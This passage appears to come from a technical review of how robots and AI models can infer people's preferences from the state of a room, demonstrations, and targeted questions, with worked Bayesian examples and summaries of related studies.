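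In the third experiment, the room contained two piles of crumbs, and 40 participants judged whether one or two people had been there. The correlation between their judgments and the model fell to 0.76 over 15 scenes, compared with 0.19 for surface cues. Their judgments differed most from the model in scenes where one explanation was only somewhat more probable than the other.

All these participants knew that somebody had been in the room. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner review how people detect that someone was there. Order is one cue, and people rely on it so readily that they sometimes see an agent where there was none. This tendency disappears or even reverses when gravity could have produced the order. Small mistakes are another cue. People spot a block tower with slight, humanlike errors faster than a perfectly aligned one.

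A missing trace can also be evidence, as it was with the intact vase. Lifting an upside-down cup full of rice will probably leave grains on the table, whereas lifting a cup with a few large rocks under it may leave nothing. A clean table is good evidence that nobody moved the rice, but only weak evidence that nobody moved the rocks. *What happened here?* reports that children consider how hard it would have been to hide the evidence when they interpret its absence.

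### One trace per journey

The model assumes that the person left one trace, which was equally likely to fall anywhere on the path. Suppose the crumbs are on square x, which lies on a 4-step path to goal A and an 8-step path to goal B, and that the person would take no other path to either. Then

p(x | A) = 1/4 and p(x | B) = 1/8

If both goals were equally likely beforehand, the odds are now 2 to 1 in favour of A. The distance from x to either goal makes no difference. The crumbs could have landed in more places on the longer path, so they were less likely to land on x. Chandra and colleagues make the same assumption about a snapshot of a person who is still walking.

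The 2-to-1 odds depend on each journey leaving exactly one trace. If the person instead drops crumbs on 1% of steps, the probability of a single pile at x is 0.01 × 0.99³ on the way to A and 0.01 × 0.99⁷ on the way to B. The odds are then only 1.04 to 1, because a longer walk also gives the person more chances to drop something.

Treating x as the end of the journey gives yet another answer. Suppose x is two steps from the start on both paths. A learner like RLSP, which assumes that the person acted for exactly T steps, gives the two goals even odds if T is 2, since the person would be at x under either goal. If T is 3, neither goal explains why the person is still at x. The learner may then infer that the person wanted to stand on x, in the middle of the floor. Chandra and colleagues avoid this by summing over pasts of every length and allowing for a journey that isn't over.

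### Tracing the journey backwards

The backward sampler of Chandra and colleagues, which came up earlier in connection with Deep RLSP, needs about 10 samples per goal, where the method used for the crumbs took over 300,000. Each sample joins a past traced back from x to a simulated future from x to the goal, and contributes

p(start) × weight / (steps before x + steps after x)

to the estimate of p(x | g), where the weight corrects for the way the sampler chose the past.

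For example, suppose a person heading for the goal would step onto x with probability 0.9 from the square on its left and 0.1 from the square below. The sampler has to estimate the total, 0.9 + 0.1 = 1. If it goes back to the left square 75% of the time, it gives those samples a weight of 0.9/0.75 = 1.2 and the others 0.1/0.25 = 0.4. The average weight is 0.75 × 1.2 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 1, which matches the total. If it chose the two squares equally often, the average would still be 1, but the weights would be 1.8 and 0.2, so an estimate from a small sample would be less reliable.

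Chandra and colleagues measured the error as the total variation distance from a long run of their own method, where 0 means identical probabilities and 1 means no overlap. Besides the simple room, they used a maze with locked doors and keys, and a table of letter blocks left by someone who was spelling a word when a fire alarm interrupted them.

| Task, with 10 samples per goal | Earlier method | Backward tracing |
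|---|---|---|
| Room with two doors | 0.063 | 0.026 |
| Room, starting anywhere | 0.159 | 0.054 |
| Locked doors, no key in hand | 0.409 | 0.108 |
| Letter blocks | 0.985 | 0.358 |

In the room with two doors, the earlier method was fairly accurate with 10 samples, so it probably never needed 300,000. Backward tracing helps more in the harder tasks. With the blocks, the earlier method sometimes produced no usable journeys in 1,000 attempts, though an error of 0.358 is still considerable.

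For each kind of task, 200 people also judged what the person in the snapshot wanted or, in the block task, which blocks the person had touched. Their answers correlated strongly with the model's. For instance, participants who saw someone beside a green key inferred that the person wanted the gem behind the green door.

The researchers also tried the method on problems for which they had no human judgements. In one, a snapshot shows a student coming back round a wall toward a Korean food truck, with a Lebanese truck on the far side. The model infers that the student went to look for Mexican food, found none and is settling for Korean, so it infers a belief and a preference together. In another, the model is given the position of a cart and the angle of the pole on it, but not their velocities. Using the controller's policy, it infers that a nearly fallen pole is falling fast and that the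 cart is moving quickly to get back under it. A known policy can therefore help recover the velocities that Deep RLSP received as part of its observed state.

The small number of samples makes it more plausible that people do something similar, but matching people's answers doesn't show how they reach them. In *Multimodal inference through mental simulation*, Beller, Xu and colleagues tracked people's eye movements as they judged which hole in a box a ball had fallen from. A model that simulates drops mainly from the promising holes matched both their answers and where they looked. This suggests that people simulate selectively, but it isn't evidence that they trace events backwards.

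### Whether the judgements are true

A correlation of 0.94 means that the model's conclusions closely match people's. The crumb experiments couldn't test whether those conclusions were true, because nobody had walked through the room and so there was no right answer to compare them with.

*Whodunnit?*, by Wu, Brockbank and colleagues, used scenes that did have a right answer. In a simulated house, one of two people had fetched a snack from the fridge or watched television. Ninety participants saw the room afterwards, heard a recording of what had happened, or both, and moved a slider toward the person they suspected. Complete confidence in the right person scored 100% and complete uncertainty 50%. Participants averaged about 61% with one kind of evidence and 8 points more with both. A simulation model similar to the one for crumbs predicted which scenes people would judge more or less accurately,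 with a correlation of 0.87.

Some of the evidence fitted both suspects, so the low scores don't necessarily mean that people reasoned badly. An ideal observer who correctly puts the odds at 60 to 40 will average only 52% on this measure. But people did make mistakes. In one scene, crumbs lay near one person's room, while the recorded walk back from the fridge was long enough to implicate the other. Participants who had both the crumbs and the recording largely ignored the recording.

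A robot can therefore agree with people about Alice and still be wrong. But agreeing with them is useful if she expects the robot to interpret the room as a person would, because she can then arrange the room to tell the robot something.

### Scenes arranged to inform

People often leave messages of this kind. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner give the example of a small object left on a seat to show that it is taken. Anyone could move the object, but people infer that somebody put it there on purpose. According to Bohn and Frank's *Pragmatics as Social Inference About Intentional Action*, people make such inferences by assuming that a cooperative person considered the alternatives and chose the most informative one.

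Suppose Alice wants to teach her robot to tidy up, and leaves two toys in a box as an example. The rule could be that all toys go in the box (rule A) or that only red ones do (rule B). Two red toys (state 1) fit both rules, while a red toy and a blue one (state 2) fit only A. A learner that checks only which rules fit will give each rule a probability of 1/2 if it sees state 1, and will be sure of A if it sees state 2.

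A helpful teacher takes this into account. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, model a teacher who chooses examples according to what such a learner would conclude from them:

P(state | rule) ∝ P(rule | state)^α

With α = 1, a teacher who means A shows state 1 with probability (1/2)/(1/2 + 1) = 1/3 and state 2 with probability 2/3. A teacher who means B can only show state 1. A learner that knows this and finds two red toys should favour B by 3 to 1, because a teacher who meant all toys would probably have included a blue one. If α = 2, the teacher chooses more carefully and the odds rise to 5 to 1.

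In *Communication in Action*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) compare this to hearing a friend say they ate "some of the pizza". That would be literally true if the friend had eaten all of it, but we assume some is left because otherwise the friend would have said "all".

People change their behaviour when they know that somebody will learn from it. In the first of two experiments in *Showing versus Doing*, 60 people moved around a grid with three possible goals. Half only had to reach the right goal, while the others also had to show a partner which goal it was. They could reach the upper right corner by going right and then up, or up and then right. Going right first also fits a goal in the lower right corner, so going up first is more informative. People who were showing chose the more informative route in 1.82 of 3 rounds on average, compared with 1.05 for the others. Both routes end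 on the same square, so the choice of route doesn't help a learner that sees only the final state.

The second experiment used coloured tiles that were either safe or took away points. People who were demonstrating wandered over the safe colours and revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for people who were just playing. Ho and colleagues then gave both sets of paths to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm that did not account for teaching, and it inferred the rewards more accurately from the demonstrators' paths. A teacher who could show only one state would have to convey the message through that state alone, for example by standing on an orange tile when a white one was available.

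### The fewest examples that teach a task

*Machine teaching* is the problem of choosing the smallest set of examples from which a given learner will learn the right thing. Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to a learner that infers reward weights θ. If the teacher takes action a in state s, the learner can conclude for every other action b that

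θᵀ(μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0

where μ(s, a) is the discounted total of each feature that the teacher can expect after taking a in s. Each such inequality rules out half of the possible weights, unless the two actions lead to the same totals. Many of the inequalities are redundant, so the teacher needs only enough demonstrations to cover the rest. This is a *set cover* problem, and the algorithm solves it approximately by repeatedly choosing the demonstration that covers the most inequalities still missing.

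The choice of example can matter a lot. In one grid of six squares, most demonstrations don't show whether the teacher minds stepping on grey. But a demonstration that starts in the top right corner, where the best route avoids the grey square, rules out exactly the same weights as the full policy. Larger tasks need more examples. On random 9-by-9 grids with eight features, the algorithm chose about 17 state-action pairs on average, after which the learner acted wrongly in fewer than 1% of states. An older method stopped at 5 to 8 pairs, and its learner acted wrongly in about 19% to 31% of states.

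*Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* (2023) studies a learner that copies actions instead of inferring rewards. Teaching this learner optimally also becomes a set cover problem. With four possible actions, each demonstrated state gives three inequalities. In both cases the teacher shows actions, but a single state without an action gives the learner no such inequality directly.

Even the best examples from one environment can leave several rewards possible. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents an algorithm that first chooses informative environments and then examples within them. In the house with the red and blue doors, a good teacher would demonstrate both before and after the builder swapped the doors.

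Brown and Niekum also designed a learning algorithm that assumes a teacher chose its demonstrations. It looks for rewards under which the demonstrations are both good behaviour and good teaching examples. In one test, a single path along a row of squares fitted several sets of preferences. The algorithm favoured the one in which orange and black squares were equally attractive, because a teacher who always preferred black would have shown a longer path. In a simulated ball-sorting task, it needed fewer demonstrations than a standard learner. But the demonstrations came from the teaching algorithm, so its assumption of a good teacher was correct.

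### Mistaking an accident for a message

Real people may not be trying to teach. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) consider a robot that knows pavement is fine to walk on and needs to learn whether grass is too. If grass is allowed, a person who is just walking uses either equally often, whereas a teacher always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts with even odds and sees someone on the pavement. If it assumes the person is just walking, it should think grass is forbidden with probability 2/3. If it assumes the person is teaching, it will be certain that grass is forbidden. When grass is allowed and the person is just walking, a robot that assumes teaching will therefore be certain of a false conclusion half the time.

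The opposite mistake, treating a teacher as someone who is just acting, makes the robot too cautious. Milli and Dragan prove that when the person and the robot share the same payoff, a robot that makes this mistake does at least as well as one that mistakes a non-teacher for a teacher. A robot that assumes no teaching does at least as well with a teacher as with a non-teacher, because the teacher picks examples that suit that robot. With a non-teacher, its assumption is correct, so no other robot can do better, including one that assumes teaching.

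In the coloured-tile data, Milli and Dragan found that a robot that assumed people were teaching was slightly less accurate than one that didn't, even when the people had been asked to teach. The difference was not significant, but in theory the assumption should have made the robot more accurate. One reason is that the teaching model described only 70% of these people better than the model of ordinary behaviour did. In simulations, this variation lowered the robot's accuracy to 90%, too small a drop to explain the whole result. A mixture of the two models predicted people's behaviour much better but didn't help the robot infer the rewards.

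It is easy to mistake an ordinary scene for a demonstration when only a single state is observed, because the state doesn't include the exaggerated or repeated movements that mark a demonstration. The box with two red toys favours rule B only if Alice could have put a blue toy in it. If all the toys within reach were red, she would have left the same box under either rule, and the odds should stay even. A robot that assumes she chose the toys as an example will probably leave the blue toys on the floor. If it instead assigns a 50% chance that she had a blue toy within reach and was choosing an example, the probability of two red toys under rule A is 0.5 × 1/3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2/3, and the odds favour B by only 1.5 to 1.

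## Learning what people want with little labelled feedback

A robot usually learns what people want from *labelled feedback*, which a person gives by demonstrating a task, rating an attempt, or saying which of two attempts is better. Giving this feedback takes time, and a choice between two options provides at most one bit of information. The state of a room is also evidence of what people want, and it takes them no extra work to provide because they arrange rooms for their own reasons before the robot arrives.

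The state can also reveal preferences that nobody thought to mention. Shah and colleagues point out that people easily forget preferences their surroundings already satisfy, which is why Alice didn't tell the robot to spare the vase. They connect this to the *frame problem* in artificial intelligence, where a full description of a task has to list what should stay the same as well as what should change. A questionnaire wouldn't solve this, because somebody would have to think of vases before asking about them.

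The argument for learning from the state is that people have shaped their surroundings in ways that reflect what they want, so a machine can infer what they want from those surroundings. If so, the machine should need less labelled feedback.

### How well the premises hold

It is safest to assume that people have shaped their surroundings indoors. The assumption fails for the air, which people need but didn't arrange.

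It is less certain that the way people arrange a room reflects what they want. For *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, 63 people arranged the same household objects in pictures of a kitchen and a living room. The average overlap between two people's arrangements was 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, meaning they put roughly four objects in ten in the same place. An arrangement therefore contains information about the person who made it that a general idea of tidiness doesn't. People were also more satisfied with their arrangements when they said they had put things where they fitted the room.

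But people also gave reasons that had little to do with where they wanted things. Some said that hooks were missing or labels were confusing. One participant put objects on the coffee table because they didn't seem to belong in the living room. A robot that saw only the result might conclude that the coffee table was the right place for them.

Whether a machine can infer people's preferences from what they have done depends heavily on the system and the kind of preference. In many of the results below, part of the machine's success also comes from its earlier training.

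Some evidence suggests that learning about people in advance reduces the need for labels. In *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences*, Wichers (2020) trained an agent to collect apples near a simulated person who gets angry and takes apples back if the agent takes too many. The agent can scare the person away with an electric fence, but running the fence reduces its reward, so it benefits from predicting when the person is about to get angry. Wichers then trained classifiers on 50 labelled examples to tell whether the person was satisfied. The classifier that used the agent's internal activations ranked a satisfied case above an unsatisfied one 93% of the time, compared with 80% for the one that used the raw image. When the agent had no incentive to track the person's anger, its activations were no more useful than the image.

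This agent had a lot of practice, so the experiment doesn't show that one state can replace labels. The 2019 gridworld robots did learn from one state without labels, but this also took human work, since Shah and colleagues gave them the features and dynamics and tuned how much the stated reward counted.

The vase example gives a rough idea of how many questions a state might save. Suppose Alice answers a direct question about vases correctly 95% of the time. She is then 19 times as likely to say she cares about them if she does as if she doesn't. In the earlier example with separate decisions, an intact vase after ten passes was about 630 times as likely if she cared, so it is worth slightly more than two such independent answers. That is a small saving for one vase, but a home contains hundreds of objects, and answering questions about all of them would be tedious.

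### When Alice asks for a change

The inferred reward favours the present state, but Alice usually gives an instruction because she wants something to change. The two methods that Shah and colleagues compared for combining these sources are more alike than they look. Let σ be the standard deviation of the Gaussian prior. If the robot infers Alice's weights separately and adds the instruction with λ = 1, it uses

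θ_final = θ_spec + σ²∇ ln p(s_0 | θ_Alice)

If it treats the instruction as the centre of its prior, it uses

θ_final = θ_spec + σ²∇ ln p(s_0 | θ_final)

Both methods start from the instruction and shift it in the direction that makes the observed state more probable. The only difference is that the first method calculates the shift at weights that ignore the instruction, while the second calculates it at weights that include it.

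This can matter when the instruction contradicts the state. Suppose Alice has an old vase that she could have thrown out on any of the last ten evenings. Each evening is a separate choice between keeping it, which is worth 0, and throwing it out, which is worth θ. With σ = 1, the robot infers from the ten evenings that θ is −1.63. Alice now asks the robot to throw the vase out, and her instruction gives throwing it out a weight of 2.

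Adding the two gives 0.37, so the robot throws the vase out. Using the instruction as a prior gives −0.90, so it keeps the vase. According to the model, somebody with a weight of 2 would have had an 88% chance of throwing the vase out on the first evening, so ten evenings of keeping it are strong evidence against the instruction. The model doesn't allow for Alice having changed her mind.

Adding the weights only delays the problem. After 20 evenings, the inferred weight is −2.13 and the sum is −0.13, so the robot refuses under both methods. The longer Alice has kept something, the harder it is for her to get rid of it. The two methods performed about equally well in the gridworlds, probably because the instructions there omitted preferences rather than contradicting them.

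Separating the standing constraints that a household shares from each person's errands, as proposed, would remove some conflicts. For example, it could keep the robot from doing an errand it has inferred instead of the task Alice gave it.

Separating the two doesn't help with the old vase, because everybody in the house has kept it, so the model would count keeping it as a constraint. One solution is to let an explicit request override the constraints on whatever it mentions, and to use the state only for what the request leaves out. But requests are often vague. If Alice says "clear the table", she may or may not mean the vase on it.

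Shah and colleagues suggest that in such cases the robot should tell Alice about the conflict and ask her. A full posterior over the weights would help it decide what to ask. The robot is uncertain about the carpet, so it can ask whether she minds people walking on it. It is confident that she wanted to keep the vase, so it can point out that she has kept it until now and ask whether she is sure.

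### Tidying the way the owner would

Researchers can measure what a user's own data contribute by training a model only on that data. In *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance*, Collin and Ayub (2026) trained a small model from scratch on five earlier arrangements one person had made with the same furniture. The model learns a list of 32 numbers for each object and each surface. It scores each possible place by how well the object matches the surface, the things already on it, and the rest of the scene.

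On real arrangements by 72 people, the small model put 59% of objects where their owner had put them. A method that used the language model GPT-4 to work out the owner's preferences also scored 59%. Collin and Ayub combined the two, using the language model only when the small model gave its top two choices nearly equal probabilities, and this scored 61%. Once the robot had five arrangements by the same person, the language model's general knowledge of homes added little. Without any earlier arrangements, the small model would have nothing to learn from, but a language model can still make a sensible guess.

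Another method, APRICOT, normally asks the user questions when their preferences are ambiguous. With the questions turned off for this comparison, it scored 53%.

Collin and Ayub also ran tests with simulated users who have unusual preferences. One wants as many objects on display as possible, another keeps everything low and within reach, and a third leaves most objects out of the room. A language model invented these users and their arrangements because real data of this kind are hard to collect. The test can therefore show whether a system follows an unusual rule, but not how real people with unusual tastes behave.

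| Share of objects handled correctly | Small model trained on the user | Language model | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects that belonged in the room | 17% | 30% | 25% |
| Objects that should have been left out | 56% | 22% | 47% |
| All objects | 38% | 25% | 39% |

The language model was better at choosing a place for an object, but it often placed objects the user didn't want in the room. For the user who left most objects out of the room, the small model scored 77% and the language model 26%. About 72% of this user's objects belonged nowhere, so a robot that did nothing would have scored nearly as well as the small model. For the user who wanted everything on display, none of the systems scored above 28%.

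Real rooms also contain mistakes, such as a mug somebody forgot to put away. When Collin and Ayub moved one of five visible objects, or two of ten, to the wrong place, no system's accuracy fell by more than 1.4 percentage points. But the earlier arrangements were still available, so the test doesn't show what would happen if a misleading scene were the robot's only evidence.

Some useful knowledge about objects may not show in their arrangement at all. *EgoAsk* (2026) includes ownership and emotional value among the things a household robot needs to know about particular objects. A chipped mug at the back of a cupboard may be rubbish or an heirloom, so the robot should probably ask before throwing it away.

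People can also describe their priorities directly. In *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, a planner used each person's answers to a short questionnaire and information from earlier arrangements to predict where they would put things. For four people with different priorities, it predicted the right place for 40%, 60%, 80% and 90% of the objects. It did worst for the person who weighted all the considerations equally, but four people are too few to show a pattern.

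### What three demonstrations add

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring the Unspoken*, tested whether AI models could infer a user's unstated preferences. They defined 290 preferences for a simulated household, such as whether perishable food goes in the fridge and whether to wash fruit before cutting it. In each test, they showed the model three episodes of the user's behaviour in various tasks and rooms. They then gave it a vague instruction in a new room, such as "prepare an apple", and asked it to name the preference that applied.

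They also ran the test without the three episodes, which shows how often the model could guess the preference from the instruction and the room alone. They gave GPT-5.5 written records of the user's actions and gave Gemini-3.1-Pro video.

| Model | Kind of preference | With three episodes | Without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | How to handle or store things | 92% | 82% |
| GPT-5.5 | Order of tasks | 78% | 19% |
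| Gemini-3.1-Pro | How to handle or store things | 63% | 32% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | Order of tasks | 52% | 14% |

GPT-5.5 scored 82% on how each user handled and stored things without seeing the user at all, so its score of 92% after seeing the episodes doesn't show that it learned much from the user. For the order of tasks, its score rose by 59 percentage points when it saw the episodes, so most of that information came from the user.

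The episodes helped most with preferences that a final state would often not show. A clean kitchen and a tidy fridge look the same whichever the user dealt with first. The final state is better at showing where things go, but the model's default guesses about that were already good.

Xu and colleagues don't report separate results for people with unusual preferences. The default guesses presumably work because many of the preferences are conventional, so the guesses would help less with a user who keeps eggs in the pantry when most people keep them in the fridge.

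The models also made better plans when they first wrote the preference down. GPT-5.5's plans were on average 14.0 edits away from the correct ones when it planned directly from the episodes, 7.5 when it stated the preference first, and 5.0 when it was given the correct preference. The user can also read and correct a written preference before the robot acts.

### Examples, edits and computer files

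Language models have learned a lot about what people generally want, so they can suggest a user's preference from very little evidence. But the suggestion is often too general to be useful. *PREDICT* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by comparing what the user did with what the model would have done.

The model attempts the task using its current guess about the user's preferences. If its attempt differs from the user's example, it revises the guess to explain the difference and tries again, up to three times. For example, if the user's email contains emojis and the model's doesn't, the model may add "use emojis" to its list of the user's preferences. This resembles the vase example, where the evidence came from comparing the observed room with the one an indifferent Alice would probably have left.

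The method then checks each guessed preference against other examples from the same user. The language model rates each example from −2, if it strongly contradicts the preference, to +2, if it strongly confirms it. The method drops any preference with an average rating below 0.25. For example, ratings of 2, 0 and −1 average 0.33, so the method keeps that preference. It needs at least two examples before it can drop a preference, so it keeps a mistaken guess based on a single example.

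With five examples per user, PREDICT did 66.2% better than behaviour cloning in a gridworld. In writing tasks, it did 41.0% better than CIPHER, an earlier method designed to learn from users' edits to a draft. But GPT-4o both simulated the users in the writing tasks and inferred their preferences. A model may infer the preferences of a copy of itself more easily than those of a person.

People arrange the files on their computers much as they arrange a room. In *FileGram*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent play 20 invented users, each doing 32 tasks such as organising or summarising files. They then tested whether a language model could answer questions about each user's habits, such as whether the user made many small edits or rewrote whole documents.

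The model answered 25.4% of the questions correctly without any information about the user. Its accuracy rose to 48.0% when it received the full record of the user's actions and file changes, and to 59.6% with a memory system that counted particular actions. Systems that summarised each session in words did worse because they described users with different habits in the same general terms, such as "structured" and "methodical".

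Liu and colleagues conclude that the contents of a shared workspace are weaker evidence about a user than a record of what the user did there. Even the record of one session wasn't very informative. The best system matched a session to the correct user out of four 35.2% of the time, compared with 25.7% for the model without any evidence.

The best system scored only 8.5 out of 100 at predicting what real people would do next from recordings of their screens. These people were acting out habits the researchers had assigned, so the test doesn't show how well the systems would recognise people's own habits.

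Some files contain explicit preferences. *HippoCamp* (2026) includes tasks such as planning a person's afternoon from the calendars, messages and other files on their computer. An agent that finds the note "no meetings after four" doesn't need to infer much.

A long record can also leave it unclear which preference matters for the current request. In *PersonaTrail* (2026), agents infer what people like from their browsing history. One user often clicks on mystery films and also on films with ratings above 6.0. A program that picked the most frequent choice reached accuracies of 86.0% and 77.6%, but only when the researchers specified which type of preference to look for. Without that, it couldn't determine whether a request was about the genre or the rating.

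Other designers prompt the model not to guess. *AdaptArena* (2026) instructs a web agent to rely only on actions it can see, and *PersonalAlign* (2026) tells its model to answer "None" when the evidence is weak. Such prompts may help, but they don't show how much of an answer still comes from the model's assumptions. To measure that, researchers need to withhold the user's data and see how much the accuracy falls, as Xu and colleagues did.

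### Look first, then ask

A few questions can settle much of what the state leaves open. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, studied a robot that can learn from demonstrations and can also ask which of two movements a person prefers. They argue that the robot should use the demonstrations first. If D is the demonstrations and q is the person's answers, the total information about the weights θ is

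I(θ; D, q) = I(θ; D) + I(θ; q | D)

The demonstrations provide the same information whenever they arrive. The answers can provide more if the robot chooses its questions after seeing the demonstrations, because it can then avoid asking about what it has already learned from them.

This follows directly for a single question, since the robot picks the most informative question available given the demonstrations. It is less certain for a series of questions, because the robot chooses each one without planning ahead. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee the best series.

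The same reasoning applies to any evidence the robot gets without asking a question, including the state of a room. Suppose the robot doesn't know whether Alice likes or dislikes people walking on the carpet, or whether she would rather keep the vase or break it. Before it looks at the room, it considers both answers to each question equally likely, so a reliable answer to either question would give it one bit of information. After it sees that the vase has survived ten passes, it puts the probability that she prefers it broken at only about 0.2%. Asking about the vase would now give it about 0.02 bits, while asking about the carpet would still give it one bit, so it will ask about the carpet.

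Bıyık and colleagues give a rule for when to stop asking questions. From the information the robot expects to gain from a question, it subtracts a penalty for asking, such as for the person's time. It stops when the result is negative for even the best question. With a penalty of 0.1 bits per question, the robot should ask about the carpet but not about the vase. The rule doesn't account for how much harm a mistake would do, though. If Alice asks the robot to throw something valuable away, it may be worth checking even when the robot is almost sure that she means it.

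A good question is also one that the person can answer. The expected information from a question is

H(answer) − E[H(answer | θ)]

The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the answer, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the person's weights. Suppose a self-driving car is learning how fast its owner likes to merge into traffic, and any speed from 20 to 30 miles per hour seems equally likely. Asking whether the owner prefers 24.9 or 25.1 would split the range in half, but the owner can't tell the two apart and would answer almost at random. Both terms are then close to one bit, so the robot would learn almost nothing from the answer. An older method for choosing questions considered only the robot's uncertainty and could offer two identical options. People in the experiments found questions chosen with the new formula easier to answer.

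In simulations, a robot that saw one demonstration and asked 10 questions learned as much about the reward as a robot that asked 20 to 35 questions without seeing a demonstration. But on a robot-arm task where good demonstrations were hard to give, the robot learned more slowly after three demonstrations than after one, because poor demonstrations made it more confident in the wrong weights.

Fifteen people also taught a real robot arm in two ways. They preferred giving one demonstration and answering 15 questions to giving five demonstrations, and they thought the robot did the task better when taught that way. They didn't find answering questions easier, partly because the robot took about 45 seconds to generate each one.

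These savings come from a full demonstration, which contains much more information than a single state. A single state should save fewer questions, but it also requires less from the person, and many people in the study struggled to control the arm.

Asking users questions saves effort only if the system remembers the answers. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tested whether personal AI agents remember how a user wants them to behave, for example whether to send reminders without being asked. When the agents searched their stored memories, the user's stated preference appeared in the results in only 7 of 334 tests. When they kept their memories in files, it appeared in 60 of 111. In one case, all the systems had stored a user's objection to an unprompted reminder, but the agent saw it only when the memories were kept in files.

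### Preferences that form along the way

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that people have several layers of preference, from momentary urges to lasting values, and that these can conflict. Preferences also change with age, mood and circumstances, and people form some of them only when they have to choose. Kanwal and Tran therefore reject the assumption used so far, that Alice's preferences exist before the robot arrives and the robot only has to discover them.

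A room may therefore reflect only one layer of a person's preferences. If Alice keeps biscuits on the counter and fruit in a drawer, the arrangement may show what she reaches for when she's hungry, but not that she wishes she ate differently. A robot that refills the biscuits every morning supports her habit and makes it harder for her to change it.

Asking Alice what she wants can influence her answer. Kanwal and Tran describe experiments in which people judged a medical treatment more favourably when told how many patients would survive than when told the equivalent number who would die. People also often like an option more after choosing it. A robot that asks Alice to choose between two ways of arranging her shelves may therefore create some of the preference it records.

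This is a serious objection to treating an inferred reward as permanent, but it doesn't affect every inference equally. According to research that Kanwal and Tran cite, choosing changes people's preferences mostly when those preferences are weak or uncertain. If Alice has carefully walked around a vase for years, a question from the robot is unlikely to change her preference. But she may never have thought about the carpet, which is what the robot has most reason to ask about, so the way it asks could easily influence her answer. The robot could reduce its influence by letting her say that she doesn't mind, and by treating her answer as something that may change.

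The state has an advantage here because Alice arranged the room before the robot could influence her, but this advantage disappears once the robot starts tidying. Suppose it puts the mugs on the left-hand shelf and Alice leaves them there because moving them isn't worth the trouble. If the robot later treats their position as her choice, it will become more confident in its own guess. It can avoid this mistake by recording which objects it moved and not counting their positions as her choices. But Alice may also have got used to finding the mugs there, and the robot can't tell from the shelf whether she would have come to prefer them there without it.
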